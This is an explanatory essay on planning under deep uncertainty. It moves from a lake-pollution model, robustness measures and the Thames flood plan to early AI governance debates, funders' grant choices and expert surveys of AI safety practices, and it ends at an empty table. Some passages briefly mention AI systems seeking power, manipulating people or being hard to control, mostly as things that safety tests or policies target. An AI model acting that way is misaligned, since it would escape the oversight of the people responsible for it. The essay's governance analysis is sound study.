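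A university exercise, ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), sets out the model and reruns part of it. Each year the amount of phosphorus in the lake is

X(next year) = B·X + b + L, plus r if X has reached the threshold.

B is the share of phosphorus that stays in the lake from one year to the next (0.2), b is the natural inflow (0.1 on average, with random variation), and L is the pollution the town allows. Once the lake turns cloudy, recycling of the phosphorus already in it adds r (0.25) every year. The town gains 1 for each unit of pollution it allows and loses 10 for each year the lake is cloudy.

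While the lake is clear, phosphorus settles at about (b + L)/(1 − B). If the town allows pollution of 0.31, the level is about 0.51. A lake with a threshold of 0.9 stays clear at that level, but one with a threshold of 0.3 turns cloudy within a year. Stopping all pollution would not normally clear it again, because the recycled phosphorus alone keeps the level at about (0.25 + 0.1)/0.8 = 0.44. With the higher threshold, the town could reverse its mistake by cutting pollution.

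In the exercise, evidence from nearby lakes suggests that the threshold is about 0.8, though it could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. If the town trusts this estimate completely, its best plan is Strategy A, which starts at 0.31 and lets pollution rise slowly, with a safety margin. Strategy G starts close to zero and keeps a margin about twice as large. The table gives the exercise's own results for the value of each plan over 100 years, discounted at 3 per cent a year. The exercise's author had to estimate Strategy G's settings from a graph and could not fully reproduce the original paper.

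| | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 15.2 | −310.8 |
| Strategy G | 7.3 | −17.4 |
| Regret of choosing A | 0 | 293.4 |
| Regret of choosing G | 8.0 | 0 |

Under one definition that Lempert and Collins use, a robust plan gives up a little performance under the best estimate to be less sensitive to an error in that estimate. They score each plan by a weighted average of its regrets: V = z × (regret if the best estimate is right) + (1 − z) × (regret in the worst case), where z is the weight the town puts on its estimate. In the exercise's two-plan version, A scores (1 − z) × 293.4 and G scores z × 8.0. A scores lower only if z/(1 − z) is greater than 293.4/8.0, or about 37, so the town should choose A only if it would give odds of more than 37 to 1 that the threshold is the high one. Two citizens who put those odds at 3 to 1 and 20 to 1 can therefore both vote for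 G.

Lempert and Collins also tried two other definitions of robustness: performing well enough across a wide range of futures, and keeping options open. All three definitions led to similar strategies. They argue that these approaches capture the spirit of the precautionary principle, the rule that a lack of certainty is no excuse for risking serious harm, while addressing some of its shortcomings. For example, the town can compare regrets to decide how much development to give up for a small reduction in the chance of a cloudy lake, but a rule of avoiding any such chance gives it no way to make that tradeoff.

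The robust strategies could be preferable to the optimal one if the uncertainty was deep enough and the town had enough different plans to choose from. With only a reckless plan and a very cautious one, there may be no good compromise. The model also favors caution because the loss from a cloudy year is about 30 times the gain from a year of pollution at 0.31. If a mistake were roughly as harmful as an unnecessary precaution, the town would have far less reason to depart from its best estimate.

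The model also assumes that the town agrees on what the decision is about. In practice, some citizens might think the problem is pollution while others think it is who gets to build by the water. Lempert and Turner (2020), in *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, argue that the usual quantitative tools are of little use in such disputes because they compare choices within a single view of the problem. They use the same lake to show how RDM could help.

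### When measures of robustness disagree

The three definitions gave the same result for the lake, but planners can't count on such agreement. In *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (2015), Herman, Reed and colleagues compared two measures based on regret with two based on meeting a standard. They found that the choice of measure could change which plan came out best, though the two regret measures tended to agree.

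Suppose the city from the earlier example can build a reservoir, a desalination plant or a mixture of smaller schemes. The table gives invented figures for reliability, the percentage of years in which supply meets demand.

| Plan | Very wet | Wet | Normal | Dry | Very dry | Mean | Lowest | Largest regret | Futures with at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir | 100 | 100 | 95 | 70 | 0 | 73 | 0 | 40 | 3 of 5 |
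| Mixed schemes | 85 | 85 | 80 | 80 | 10 | 68 | 10 | 30 | 4 of 5 |
| Desalination | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 35 | 0 of 5 |

The reservoir has the best mean. The desalination plant has the best worst case, although it never reaches the 80 per cent standard. The mixed schemes have the smallest maximum regret and meet the standard most often. Any of the three plans could therefore be accurately described as the most robust, depending on the measure used.

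McPhail and colleagues counted how often such disagreements arise in more realistic cases. They applied ten measures to three sets of plans and checked whether two measures ranked each pair of plans in the same order. One case was the water supply of southern Adelaide in Australia, with 72 plans and 125 scenarios. Maximin, which ranks plans by their worst result, and minimax regret gave the same order for only 46 per cent of the pairs. For flood protection at Lake Como in Italy, with 19 plans and 28 scenarios, the figure was 98 per cent.

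The measures were the same in both places, so the difference came from the plans and scenarios. Many of the Adelaide plans had a reliability of zero in their worst scenario. Maximin therefore ranked them as equal, however well they did in other scenarios, while their regret could still differ. Maximin would likewise be of little use in the example if the very dry future left all three plans at zero.

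At Lake Como, the results also depended on whether plans were judged on flooding or irrigation. McPhail and colleagues ranked the same 19 operating policies by minimax regret and by "undesirable deviations", which adds up how far a plan falls below its own median result in the worse half of scenarios. The two measures agreed on 97 per cent of pairs of policies for flooding but on only 6 per cent for irrigation, where the rankings were almost reversed. McPhail and colleagues attribute the disagreement on irrigation to changes in snowfall and snowmelt, which make it harder to fill the lake for the summer and affect some policies much more than others. Another reason is probably that a consistently poor plan can do well on undesirable deviations, because its bad results are close to its median.

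Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016), in *How robust is a robust policy?*, recommend using several measures together. They tested five measures on policies to make Europe's energy system more sustainable, and found it especially informative to report a policy's average performance separately from its variation. This doesn't remove the disagreement, but it lets decision-makers see what they are giving up. A council, for example, may then knowingly accept a lower average in return for protection against a severe drought.

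### Adaptive pathways

RDM can show the city that the mixed schemes fail in a very dry climate, but the city may not have to pay now to prepare for that climate. It could start with the mixed schemes and add a desalination plant if the droughts get worse. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a way to plan such sequences.

Planners begin by finding the conditions under which each measure stops meeting its objective, which Haasnoot and colleagues call its adaptation tipping point. Suppose a sea wall gives enough protection until the sea has risen by 60 centimetres. The sea would take 100 years to rise that far at 6 millimetres a year, and 50 years at 12 millimetres a year. Planners can all use the 60-centimetre threshold even if they disagree about the rate.

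Next, they look for measures that could take over from the wall, such as raising it, building a barrier across the river mouth or moving people inland. They draw these as a map like that of an underground railway. Each line is a measure and ends where that measure stops working, and the stations mark where the town can change lines. Some lines are dead ends. If the town lets people build right up to the wall, it may have no room to raise it later. The risk of dead ends makes the reversible options that Hallegatte recommended more valuable, because they keep more lines open. The planners then choose a first measure and the small actions needed to protect the later ones, such as reserving land.

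They also have to decide when to change lines. The signpost is the sea level, and the trigger is the level at which work on the next measure begins. The trigger has to come before the tipping point, because the next measure takes time to plan, finance and build. If that takes T years and the sea rises v centimetres a year, the trigger for this wall is 60 − vT centimetres. With a lead time of 20 years and a rise of 0.6 centimetres a year, the trigger is 48 centimetres.

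If the rise speeds up to 1.2 centimetres a year, the trigger should be 36 centimetres. A town that waits for 48 centimetres will have ten years left before the wall becomes inadequate, and the replacement will be ten years late. The town therefore has to monitor the rate of rise as well as the level, and review the trigger when the rate changes. The same problem affects any policy that waits for a measurement before acting, including proposals to tighten controls on AI once a test finds a dangerous capability.

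Pathways and RDM work well together. Earlier researchers had used a computer to search for robust pathways for the Waas, an invented river based on a stretch of the Rhine delta, and found 11. In one of their case studies, McPhail and colleagues compared these pathways in 3,000 scenarios that combined changes in climate and land use with uncertainty about the strength of the dikes. On flood damage, maximin and minimax regret ranked 98 per cent of the pairs of pathways in the same order, so the choice between those two measures mattered little in this case.

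### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The best-known plan of this kind covers London and the tidal Thames, where more than a million people live in areas at risk of flooding. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk from rivers and the sea in England, published the plan in 2012. London's main defence against high tides is the Thames Barrier, a line of movable steel gates in operation since the early 1980s. Its engineers designed it to provide the full standard of protection until 2030. The agency found that, with some modifications, it could do so until about 2070.

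The planners worked with a sea-level rise of about 90 centimetres by 2100, but also examined an extreme case of 2.7 metres. They considered raising the existing walls and improving the barrier, storing tidal water on low-lying land, building a new barrier further downstream, and building a barrage with locks. These options protect against different amounts of sea-level rise. A very large structure might have been the safest choice under a maximin rule, but the city would have paid for it decades before anyone knew whether it was needed.

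The agency instead divided the century into stages. Until about 2035 it would mainly maintain and repair the defences, and then until 2050 it would raise some of them and prepare for larger changes. The choice of a long-term replacement or improvement for the barrier would come later. In the meantime, under the plan, local authorities are asked to protect the land that future defences will need. In assumption-based planning this is a hedging action. It costs much less than the defences but prevents other uses of the land.

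The agency watches ten indicators, including sea level, the height of storm surges, river flow, the condition of the defences and the number of times the barrier closes. These can be as hard to interpret as the Army's signposts. In the winter of 2013 to 2014 the barrier closed 50 times, far more than in any earlier winter. Most of these closures kept the tide out to make room for a river swollen by heavy rain. Someone who looked only at closures might have concluded that the sea was rising much faster than it was.

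After a full review, the agency updated the plan in 2023 and brought forward the date for raising the defences upstream of the barrier, through central London, from 2065 to 2050. Higher walls let the barrier stay open on more high tides, which reduces wear on the gates and leaves more time for maintenance. The updated plan also requires a decision on the long-term option by 2040, so that the chosen option can be in operation by 2070.

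The review shows the advantage of planning in stages, because the agency could change a date without abandoning the plan. It also cut the time available to pay for and build the riverside defences by 15 years. Many of these defences belong to private landowners, who have to find the money and agree to the work. A harder decision is due around 2040, when a government will have to commit to a very expensive structure whose main benefits will come long after it has left office. Setting a trigger in advance makes any delay easier to notice, but it can't force that government to act.

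### Models, the choice of futures and the cost of waiting

Many of these examples concern water, the field where planners have most often applied methods for deep uncertainty, according to the review *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*. The methods suit water planning because engineers can calculate how high a given amount of rain will raise a river behind a barrier, even if they don't know how much will fall. RDM needs a model that is at least roughly right about what each plan would do in each future. Testing more futures doesn't help if the model leaves out an important effect, as in the levee example. AI planners have no comparably good model of how a regulation changes what companies build.

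Assumption-based planning does not need a simulation, so it is easier to use when little is known, but its results depend more on who takes part. To find events that might upset the Army's plans, Dewar and colleagues asked 16 people to imagine they had been asleep for 30 years and could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. Almost half were serving officers and all of them were working at RAND, so they may have shared blind spots that an outsider would have noticed.

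The choice of futures affects these measures as much as it affects the no-regret label. If the city leaves out the very dry future as too extreme, the mixed schemes replace desalination as the plan with the best worst case, at 80 per cent. The reservoir now has the smallest maximum regret, at 10, compared with 15 for the mixed schemes. A reservoir builder would therefore have an interest in calling the very dry future unrealistic. Even 3,000 scenarios can leave things out. The Waas study varied the strength of the dikes by only 10 per cent either way, so adding more scenarios within that range could not show what would happen if the dikes were 30 per cent weaker than the engineers thought.

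Waiting for a trigger saves money only if the warning comes in time. Suppose a barrier costs £100 million and the city discounts future costs at 3 per cent a year. Building it 20 years later reduces the present value of its cost to about £55 million, a saving of £45 million. If finishing the barrier too late would lead to flood damage with a present value of £1 billion, waiting is worth it only if the chance of being too late is below 4.5 per cent. A long lead time raises that chance, as does a signpost that people can misread or dispute.

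Some warnings come only when the danger is already close. In the lake model, the town can measure the threshold accurately only once the phosphorus is near it. If the threshold is 0.3 and the town begins with Strategy A, the lake turns cloudy in the first year, before the town has learned enough to cut pollution. Strategy G reduces this risk by starting with very little pollution and increasing it slowly, which gives the town a better chance of detecting the threshold before crossing it. To learn as it goes, the town therefore has to accept slower growth from the first year, before any signpost shows that this is necessary.

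## Early caution in AI governance, 2012 to 2022

The town by the lake knows that less pollution makes a cloudy lake less likely, even though it does not know how much phosphorus is too much. In the 2010s, people who worried about advanced AI often did not know even whether a given action would reduce the danger. A law that slowed AI companies in one country might make the world safer, or it might let less careful developers elsewhere take the lead. For about a decade, many funders and researchers who took the danger seriously concentrated on research and training and were slow to campaign for laws.

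### Bostrom's chain of reversals

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, made the general argument for caution in a talk to supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, describes a hiker who is working out how much water to carry and exactly which way to walk, and who then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose. The earlier fine-tuning is now worthless. A crucial consideration does the same to a plan for improving the world, and several can follow one another, each reversing the previous verdict. Bostrom's example from technology policy is whether to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules:

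1. Fund it, because it could bring better medicine, manufacturing and clean energy.
2. Don't fund it, because armies or terrorists could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction.
3. Fund it, because somebody will develop it anyway, and if responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will do it.
4. Don't add funding, because the responsible developers are already ahead, and more money would only leave less time to prepare for the dangers.
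5. Fund it now, because nobody will prepare seriously until a large project is under way. A project that starts earlier begins from less knowledge and takes longer, which leaves more time to prepare.
6. Oppose funding, because it would be better to develop superintelligent AI first. Such AI could protect people from nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to protect them from AI.
7. Don't oppose funding, because a small group can hardly change a national budget, and its opposition would alienate scientists whom it could otherwise persuade to add safeguards.

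The verdict has changed six times, and Bostrom saw no clear reason to think that the chain ends there.

The chain overstates the problem somewhat by treating each new argument as decisive. Whether governments prepare only once a large project has begun is a factual question, and a funder could give that claim a probability of one in three instead of accepting it outright. But the funder must still allow for arguments that nobody has thought of yet. Suppose a policy looks worth +10, but there is a 40 per cent chance that some undiscovered consideration makes it worth −10. Its expected value is then 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or +2. Because new crucial considerations turn up every so often, Bostrom recommends that people change their estimates less than the latest argument seems to justify.

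He thinks such reversals are less common in private life, because billions of people have already tried to live well and have learned from the results. Nobody has comparable experience of steering a civilisation through the arrival of superintelligent AI. In his most extreme example, a secretary in Oxford's computer science department sets up a mailing list that saves everyone time. If faster computer science brings dangerous AI closer, the list may do more harm than good in expectation. The effect of one mailing list is surely tiny, but if this method leaves even its value in doubt, a legislator cannot easily use it to decide which bill to support.

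### Strategic analysis and capacity building

Bostrom looked for rough indicators of humanity's long-term prospects, similar to those chess players use to judge a position. A player can't calculate every line to the end of the game, so they look some moves ahead and judge the resulting position by things like which pieces are left and how freely they can move. A good indicator of humanity's prospects has to be easy to apply to a particular action, and people need strong reasons to believe that more of it is better. "Maximise expected value" is too hard to apply. The number of people in a room is easy to apply, but nobody knows whether increasing it makes the world better.

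His own guesses were tentative. He wanted slower progress in computer hardware and somewhat slower progress in AI, along with faster progress in methods for controlling AI and more international cooperation. He also wanted the leading AI project to be years ahead of its nearest rival, so that it would have time to slow down near the end and add safety measures. He found it very difficult to tell whether faster economic growth would be good.

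Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also from 2014, gives advice based on this thinking. According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading-group guide to the last chapter, he favoured projects that were good in many scenarios and on many moral views and would achieve a lot for the effort. He picked out two objectives on these grounds: strategic analysis, which includes the search for crucial considerations, and capacity building, which means bringing together capable people and donors who take the future seriously and can respond to new information. He also thought that technical safety work and the promotion of good practice among AI researchers might be cost-effective.

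Neither objective commits anyone to a particular law, which is much of the appeal. If the analysts find a reason to change course, an informed group of donors can change with them. But a group also acquires staff, allies and a reputation for certain opinions, which make changing course harder. Bostrom recommended building wiser institutions as a reasonable guess, and conceded in his talk that a crucial consideration might show even that to be a mistake.

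A reader commenting on the guide objected that preferring robust projects to those with the highest expected value looks like ambiguity aversion, the tendency to prefer known odds to unknown ones. Suppose project A yields +3 in every scenario, while project B yields +10 or −2 with equal probability. B's average is +4, so a donor who funds many such projects would do better with B. The reader acknowledged that robustness could matter if people overestimate their projects' benefits and underestimate the harms. If B's real results are +8 and −4, its average is +2 and A is better. The case for robustness then depends on how biased donors are, and the reader noted that Bostrom had not made that case.

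### Early rules, dangerous ideas and the most optimistic actor

In his talk, Bostrom also warned against acting hastily, particularly in ways that nobody can undo. Early AI laws carry this risk. A legislature that regulates before it understands the technology may control the wrong thing. Companies and agencies then organise themselves around the rule, and some will defend it. Their investment can keep a bad rule in place after its faults have become obvious.

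Campaigning for a law can do harm even if the law never passes, because warning that a technology could decide wars also draws generals' attention to it. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany would build a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

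*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses Rotblat's story as a possible example of a wider problem. Suppose several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and all of them want what is best but judge the step's value independently. Even if most of them recognise that the step is harmful, it will happen if one of them is optimistic enough. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. The grazier Thomas Austin did so in 1859, expecting little harm, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

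The problem grows with the number of actors. Let the true value of the step be V, and let each actor's estimate be V plus an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If V is −1, an actor mistakes the step for a good one only when the error is greater than 1, which has a probability p of about 0.16. The chance that at least one of N actors makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

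| Number of actors who could take the step alone | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone takes it | 16% | 29% | 58% | 82% | 97% |

The harm in this example occurs because the decision follows the highest estimate, even though nobody is selfish or reckless and their estimates are as likely to be too low as too high.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the actors pool their information, or that each act only when its estimate is more than barely positive. In one version of their model, where good steps are as common as bad ones, the best threshold for a group of four is an estimate of about +1. This threshold lowers the chance that one of the four takes a step worth −1 from 50 to 9 per cent. However, it also gives the group a 6 per cent chance of missing a step worth +1, which it would otherwise almost never miss.

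The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any party can block a decision. If each of five governments can veto changes to a treaty, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one will veto a change whose true value is +1. This strengthens the worry about early international rules, because one government can prevent the others from correcting a mistake.

This model fits some decisions about AI much better than others. A researcher can publish a dangerous method without anyone's permission, a concern that recurs in later disputes about openness in AI research, but a campaign group can't pass a law by itself. The model also assumes that people's errors are independent, although people in a small field read the same essays and tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, adding more actors would leave the chance at 16 per cent. Where most people are too timid about new ideas,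 the lone optimist will often be right. A reply called *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their principle.

### How Open Philanthropy chose its grants

Funders also faced these questions, because they had to decide how to spend their budgets. Luke Muehlhauser's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) explains how Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, had made its choices. It begins with the success of two foundations that in 1991 funded work on the danger that Soviet nuclear weapons would fall into the wrong hands. The resulting report helped persuade the US Senate to pass the Nunn-Lugar Act, and by 2013 the programme the act created had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

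Muehlhauser wanted AI policy to have effects on that scale. He was concerned with transformative AI, which he defines as software that changes the world's course at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. But he found it difficult to name goals that would clearly help. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the chance of a catastrophe, or increase it by favouring countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might speed up economic growth and so make politics less of a struggle over fixed resources, but it might also leave too little time to develop and test safety measures.

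Open Philanthropy illustrated the cost of this sign uncertainty with two imaginary grants of $1 million:

| | Chance of −100 units | Chance of no effect | Chance of +100 units | Expected benefit | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant that may fail | 0% | 60% | 40% | 40 units | $25,000 |
| Grant that may do harm | 20% | 40% | 40% | 20 units | $50,000 |

Both grants have the same chance of a large success, but the possibility of harm halves the second grant's expected benefit, which remains positive. A foundation that refused to pay more than $30,000 per unit would therefore fund the first and reject the second. This is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which is less strict than a no-regret test because it can allow a grant that might backfire.

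Muehlhauser had encountered sign uncertainty, or doubt about whether an action would help or harm, more often in governance than in technical research on making AI systems do what their designers intend. The foundation therefore favoured scholarships, career advice, training for officials, and research on how AI might develop and which goals would help. It also supported a few goals it had come to believe in, such as better methods for gaining confidence that an advanced AI system will behave as intended. It had no concrete list of such goals because its views were still changing too much.

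Despite this caution, the foundation made grants at least partly in the hope of influencing AI governance. Muehlhauser lists 37, the first in 2015 and 17 of them in 2020. Some of the money went to organisations that advised the US government on technological competition between great powers. Such advice can make officials more careful, but it can also convince them that they are in a race. The foundation paid for advice and training and left the choice of policy to others, but it remained partly responsible for what they recommended.

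### A careful leader or a slower race

Much of the sign uncertainty comes from a conflict between two ways of making advanced AI safer. A funder can help a careful company or country build it first. This usually means giving it more money, people or computing power, which speeds up AI development and puts pressure on its rivals. Or the funder can press everyone to cooperate and slow down. Careful developers are the most likely to comply, so this may leave a less careful one in the lead. Bostrom tentatively wanted both more international cooperation and a single project with a long lead.

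Which aim should come first depends heavily on how hard it is to keep advanced AI under control. Suppose that supporting a careful company reduces the chance of a reckless winner by 10 percentage points but also speeds up development, and that a reckless winner would be as bad as a fatal accident. If control is easy, the extra haste adds only 2 points to the chance of an accident, so the support is worthwhile. If control is hard, the haste adds 20 points and the support does harm. With these invented numbers, the funder should help the company only if the chance that control is hard is below about 44 per cent. Experts disagreed widely about how hard control would be, so more research on that question could be worth a great deal, even to a funder who would use it only for this decision.

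The value of a few actions depends less on who is right in this disagreement. Protecting a trained system from theft helps a careful leader keep its lead, and it also means that companies that have agreed to slow down don't have to worry about an outsider stealing the system and using it. One way to find more actions like this is to write out many situations a developer might face, decide what it should do in each, and look for steps that recur.

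### MacAskill's rules and the case against waiting

In 2022 the philosopher William MacAskill offered three rules for people in this position: take actions that seem good on many views, keep options open, and learn more. These rules are close to Bostrom's advice, and the second also resembles the Dutch planners' concern with dead ends. But the rules can conflict, because learning takes time and other people make choices in the meantime. If a government spends five years studying whether to track advanced computer chips, companies may by then have sold millions of them with no means of tracking.

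It is also unclear whether declining to act does more good than harm. If a law has a 60 per cent chance of doing good and a 40 per cent chance of doing harm, those odds are reversed for blocking it. A funder who stays out of the debate leaves the decision to companies, officials and other lobbyists. They might choose better than the funder would, but the funder needs a reason to think so other than doubt about the law.

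Whether to wait depends on how much people will learn and how much they will lose in the meantime. Suppose the law has a 60% chance of being good, is worth +10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and can't be repealed. Passing it now has an expected value of +2. If two years of research would show whether the law was good, the government could wait and pass it only if it was. Waiting would then be worth 0.6 × 10 × k, where k is the share of the effect that a later law would still have. This is better than acting now if k is above one-third. If the research had only an even chance of giving an answer, k would have to be above one-half. If it had no chance, waiting would only lose time. Bostrom's chain, in which each new thought reverses the last, gives little reason to expect a clear answer by a given date.

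Some people favoured waiting simply because they thought dangerous AI was very far away. *Superintelligence 29* quotes Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, who compared preventing evil AI to combating overpopulation on Mars. He could see no productive way to work on something that might be hundreds of years off. A reader replied that overcrowding on Mars would be easy to notice, whereas the moment when AI safety work becomes possible might be hard to recognise or come too late. The reader suggested that sceptics name in advance a test result or a level of expert opinion that would change their minds. This would work like the triggers used on the Thames, but AI had no agreed measure equivalent to sea level.

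Some people concerned about the long term did recommend specific policies. One research group's *Recommendations*, meant to be robustly beneficial across a range of futures, include keeping machine learning out of nuclear weapons systems. The group also prefers, for now, stronger regulators for particular sectors to a new international AI organisation. The nuclear proposal is easier to defend than most because it doesn't depend on when AI will match human abilities. Muehlhauser gives the example of a fairly limited AI system that causes a nuclear war because someone put it in charge of part of the command system.

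### Later comments by grantmakers

In later online discussions, grantmakers described the problem more bluntly than an official publication would. They were commenting personally and gave their numbers as rough impressions. One doubted that any action to improve the long-term future could have more than a 60 or 70 per cent chance of doing more good than harm. Another participant listed ways a promising grant for safety research might backfire. For example, the research could waste other scientists' time, encourage a company to release a more dangerous system, or prevent a small accident that would have alarmed governments into acting.

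The grantmaker who gave the 60 or 70 per cent figure was somewhat reassured by the number of grants a fund makes. Suppose a fund makes 100 grants, each with a 60 per cent chance of being worth +1 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −1. If the results are independent, the total has about a 97 per cent chance of being positive. But the grantmaker warned that real grants are not independent, because they often depend on the same view of how AI will develop. If all 100 succeed or fail together, the chance of a positive total is only 60 per cent. A single disastrous grant could also outweigh all the good ones.

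An early investor in the AI company Anthropic, who spends the returns from such investments on AI safety, wrote that sign uncertainty (not knowing whether an action helps or harms) comes up repeatedly when his fund's advisers debate grants. He accepted that it was fair to ask why someone worried about AI would invest in it, but answered that Anthropic would have found the money elsewhere and that the world would not obviously have been better if he had declined. This is the argument that someone will develop the technology anyway, and its strength depends on which alternative is considered. Any one investor may be replaceable, but if all the investors who shared his concerns had refused, the company might have had more trouble attracting staff and support. He also acknowledged that shares in a private company are hard to sell, so if dangerous AI arrives soon, much of the money may come too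 late to spend on safety.

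## Published lists of recommended AI safety practices, 2023 to 2026

In 2020 Luke Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of AI policy goals it was ready to support. In April 2023 he published a list of twelve goals, and at about the same time two groups of researchers surveyed experts about much longer lists. Companies agreed to a list of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and scientists meeting in Singapore drew up lists of research priorities in 2025 and 2026.

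These lists are based on different questions. An expert who agrees that companies should test their systems has not said how much good the tests would do, and a company that signs a pledge may be describing what it already does. How an item got onto a list therefore affects how strongly its inclusion supports calling it no-regret or robustly good.

### From doubts to twelve policies

Open Philanthropy tried to reduce its uncertainty by commissioning a survey from Rethink Priorities, a think tank that does research for funders. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities sent questions to 229 people it believed to be knowledgeable about AI governance and its long-term effects, and 107 replied (*Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, posted in 2023 under the forum names MichaelA and MaxRa).

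Respondents indicated how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals, which are more specific than "reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe" but less specific than a particular project. In global health, developing a cheaper malaria vaccine would be an intermediate goal. Supporting funding for a goal requires more than thinking it desirable, because a respondent may like a goal and still think the money would do more good elsewhere. The funding question also gives respondents who think a goal is harmful a natural way to object.

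The respondents also described their "theory of victory", meaning the overall plan by which they thought humanity could manage the arrival of transformative AI. They estimated how likely an existential catastrophe was and when transformative AI would arrive. An analyst can use these answers to check whether people who expect transformative AI in five years favour the same goals as people who expect it in thirty. That would test whether support for a goal is robust across worldviews, which a count of supporters can't show.

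The researchers posted the design publicly, but readers had to request access to the summary of results and follow rules on sharing it. When a reader asked why, MichaelA replied that the report explained the policy and that he had approved every request. In July 2023 he opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because he now saw the balance of risks and benefits differently and partly because so many people had asked for access that the folder had reached its limit.

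Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, was readier to name policies in public. He thought that the United States generally regulates too much. But surveys had found that half of the AI experts who responded saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and he considered that enough to justify ambitious regulation. His twelve ideas, none of which he claimed as his own, were:

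1. Control the export of the most capable AI models, for instance those trained with as much computing power as $1 billion could buy in 2023.
2. Require security features on advanced chips, so that officials can verify how companies use them or shut them down remotely in an emergency.
3. Track advanced chips, and require a licence to bring large numbers of them together.
4. Require a licence to develop the most capable models.
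5. Require developers to protect those models from theft, including during training.
6. Require safety tests, some of them by an independent auditor.
7. Fund particular kinds of research on how to align, understand and test AI systems.
8. Fund research on defensive information security.
9. Create a narrow exemption from antitrust law, so that companies can work together on safety and security.
10. Require developers to report certain incidents to a regulator, as airlines do.
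11. Clarify when developers are liable for concrete harm.
12. Create ways to shut down large computing clusters quickly, such as a power switch that is not connected to any network.

He attached so many warnings that the list is barely a recommendation. He said that the opinions were his own and might easily change, that many experts opposed each idea, that nobody had worked any of them out in enough detail for immediate use, and that the post was not meant to convince anyone. He also disclosed that he was an unpaid member of Anthropic's board and held no shares. His most important warning was that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny and that they could do net harm in many ways, even if his general view of the situation was right.

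He did claim that each policy would reduce existential risk "in expectation". Open Philanthropy had applied the same standard to its two imaginary grants, and it is weaker than no-regret.

Several of the twelve ideas also depend on one another. Muehlhauser warned that without chip tracking, developers could escape other rules on computing power by using undeclared chips. Without licences, a government would struggle to enforce security requirements on models it didn't know about. Anyone who judges the ideas one at a time could therefore undervalue chip tracking, which does little by itself, and overvalue the security requirements, which need tracking and licences to work.

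Muehlhauser also listed policies he had deliberately left out. A year earlier he had weakly favoured subsidies for American chip factories and AI research. He now weakly expected them to do net harm because they would probably bring transformative AI closer, though he said further analysis could change his mind again. He left out laws whose only benefit would be to slow AI progress immediately, because he thought it mattered more to be able to slow it during the most dangerous period, which was still to come, and that most of his twelve ideas would help with this. He thought the world needed global regulation but had seen no proposal for a new international body that looked both feasible and effective.

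### Fifty practices for AI companies

The largest published set of expert ratings from this period came from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. They defined AGI as AI systems that match or exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They had in mind OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Microsoft and Meta, which did similar research.

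The researchers first chose sectors, then organisations within each sector and experts within each organisation, and finally added some people from outside those organisations. They invited 92 experts and received 51 replies between 26 April and 8 May 2023. About half of the respondents worked for AI companies, and most of the rest worked at universities, think tanks or nonprofits.

The researchers also chose the 50 statements, which they took from what companies already did or had announced, published proposals and conversations with colleagues. Respondents had to answer 30 of the statements and could skip the other 20. They rated each statement on a five-point scale from −2 (strongly disagree) through 0 (neutral) to 2 (strongly agree), or said that they did not know. Half of them finished within 11 minutes.

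On average, respondents agreed with every one of the 50 statements. The mean across all of them was 1.39, and only 4.5 per cent of the 2,285 ratings expressed any disagreement. Schuett and colleagues highlight five practices that 98 per cent of respondents, or 50 of the 51, supported:

- Pre-deployment risk assessment, in which a company identifies and analyses the risks of a powerful model before releasing it.
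- Dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could, for example, help criminals, manipulate people or seek power.
- Third-party model audits, in which outsiders examine a model before its release.
- Safety restrictions on who can use a model and what they can do with it, including whether it can reach the internet.
- Red teaming, in which a company hires outsiders to attack the model and look for weaknesses.

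Two more practices reached 98 per cent: monitoring how people use a released model, and reviewing research for possible harm before publishing it. The first five had the highest average scores. Risk assessment did best, with 47 people agreeing strongly.

The three leading companies already followed many of the most popular practices. All three carried out red teaming and were working on dangerous capability tests, and OpenAI had announced plans to commission outside audits. Support was a little lower for three management structures that none of the companies appeared to have: a board risk committee (about 81 per cent), a chief risk officer (79 per cent) and an internal audit team that reports directly to the board (86 per cent). The figures were lower partly because more people answered "I don't know" about the committee and the risk officer.

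Respondents were least enthusiastic about the following five practices, listed with the lowest average score first.

| Practice | Agree | Disagree | Neither | Don't know | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
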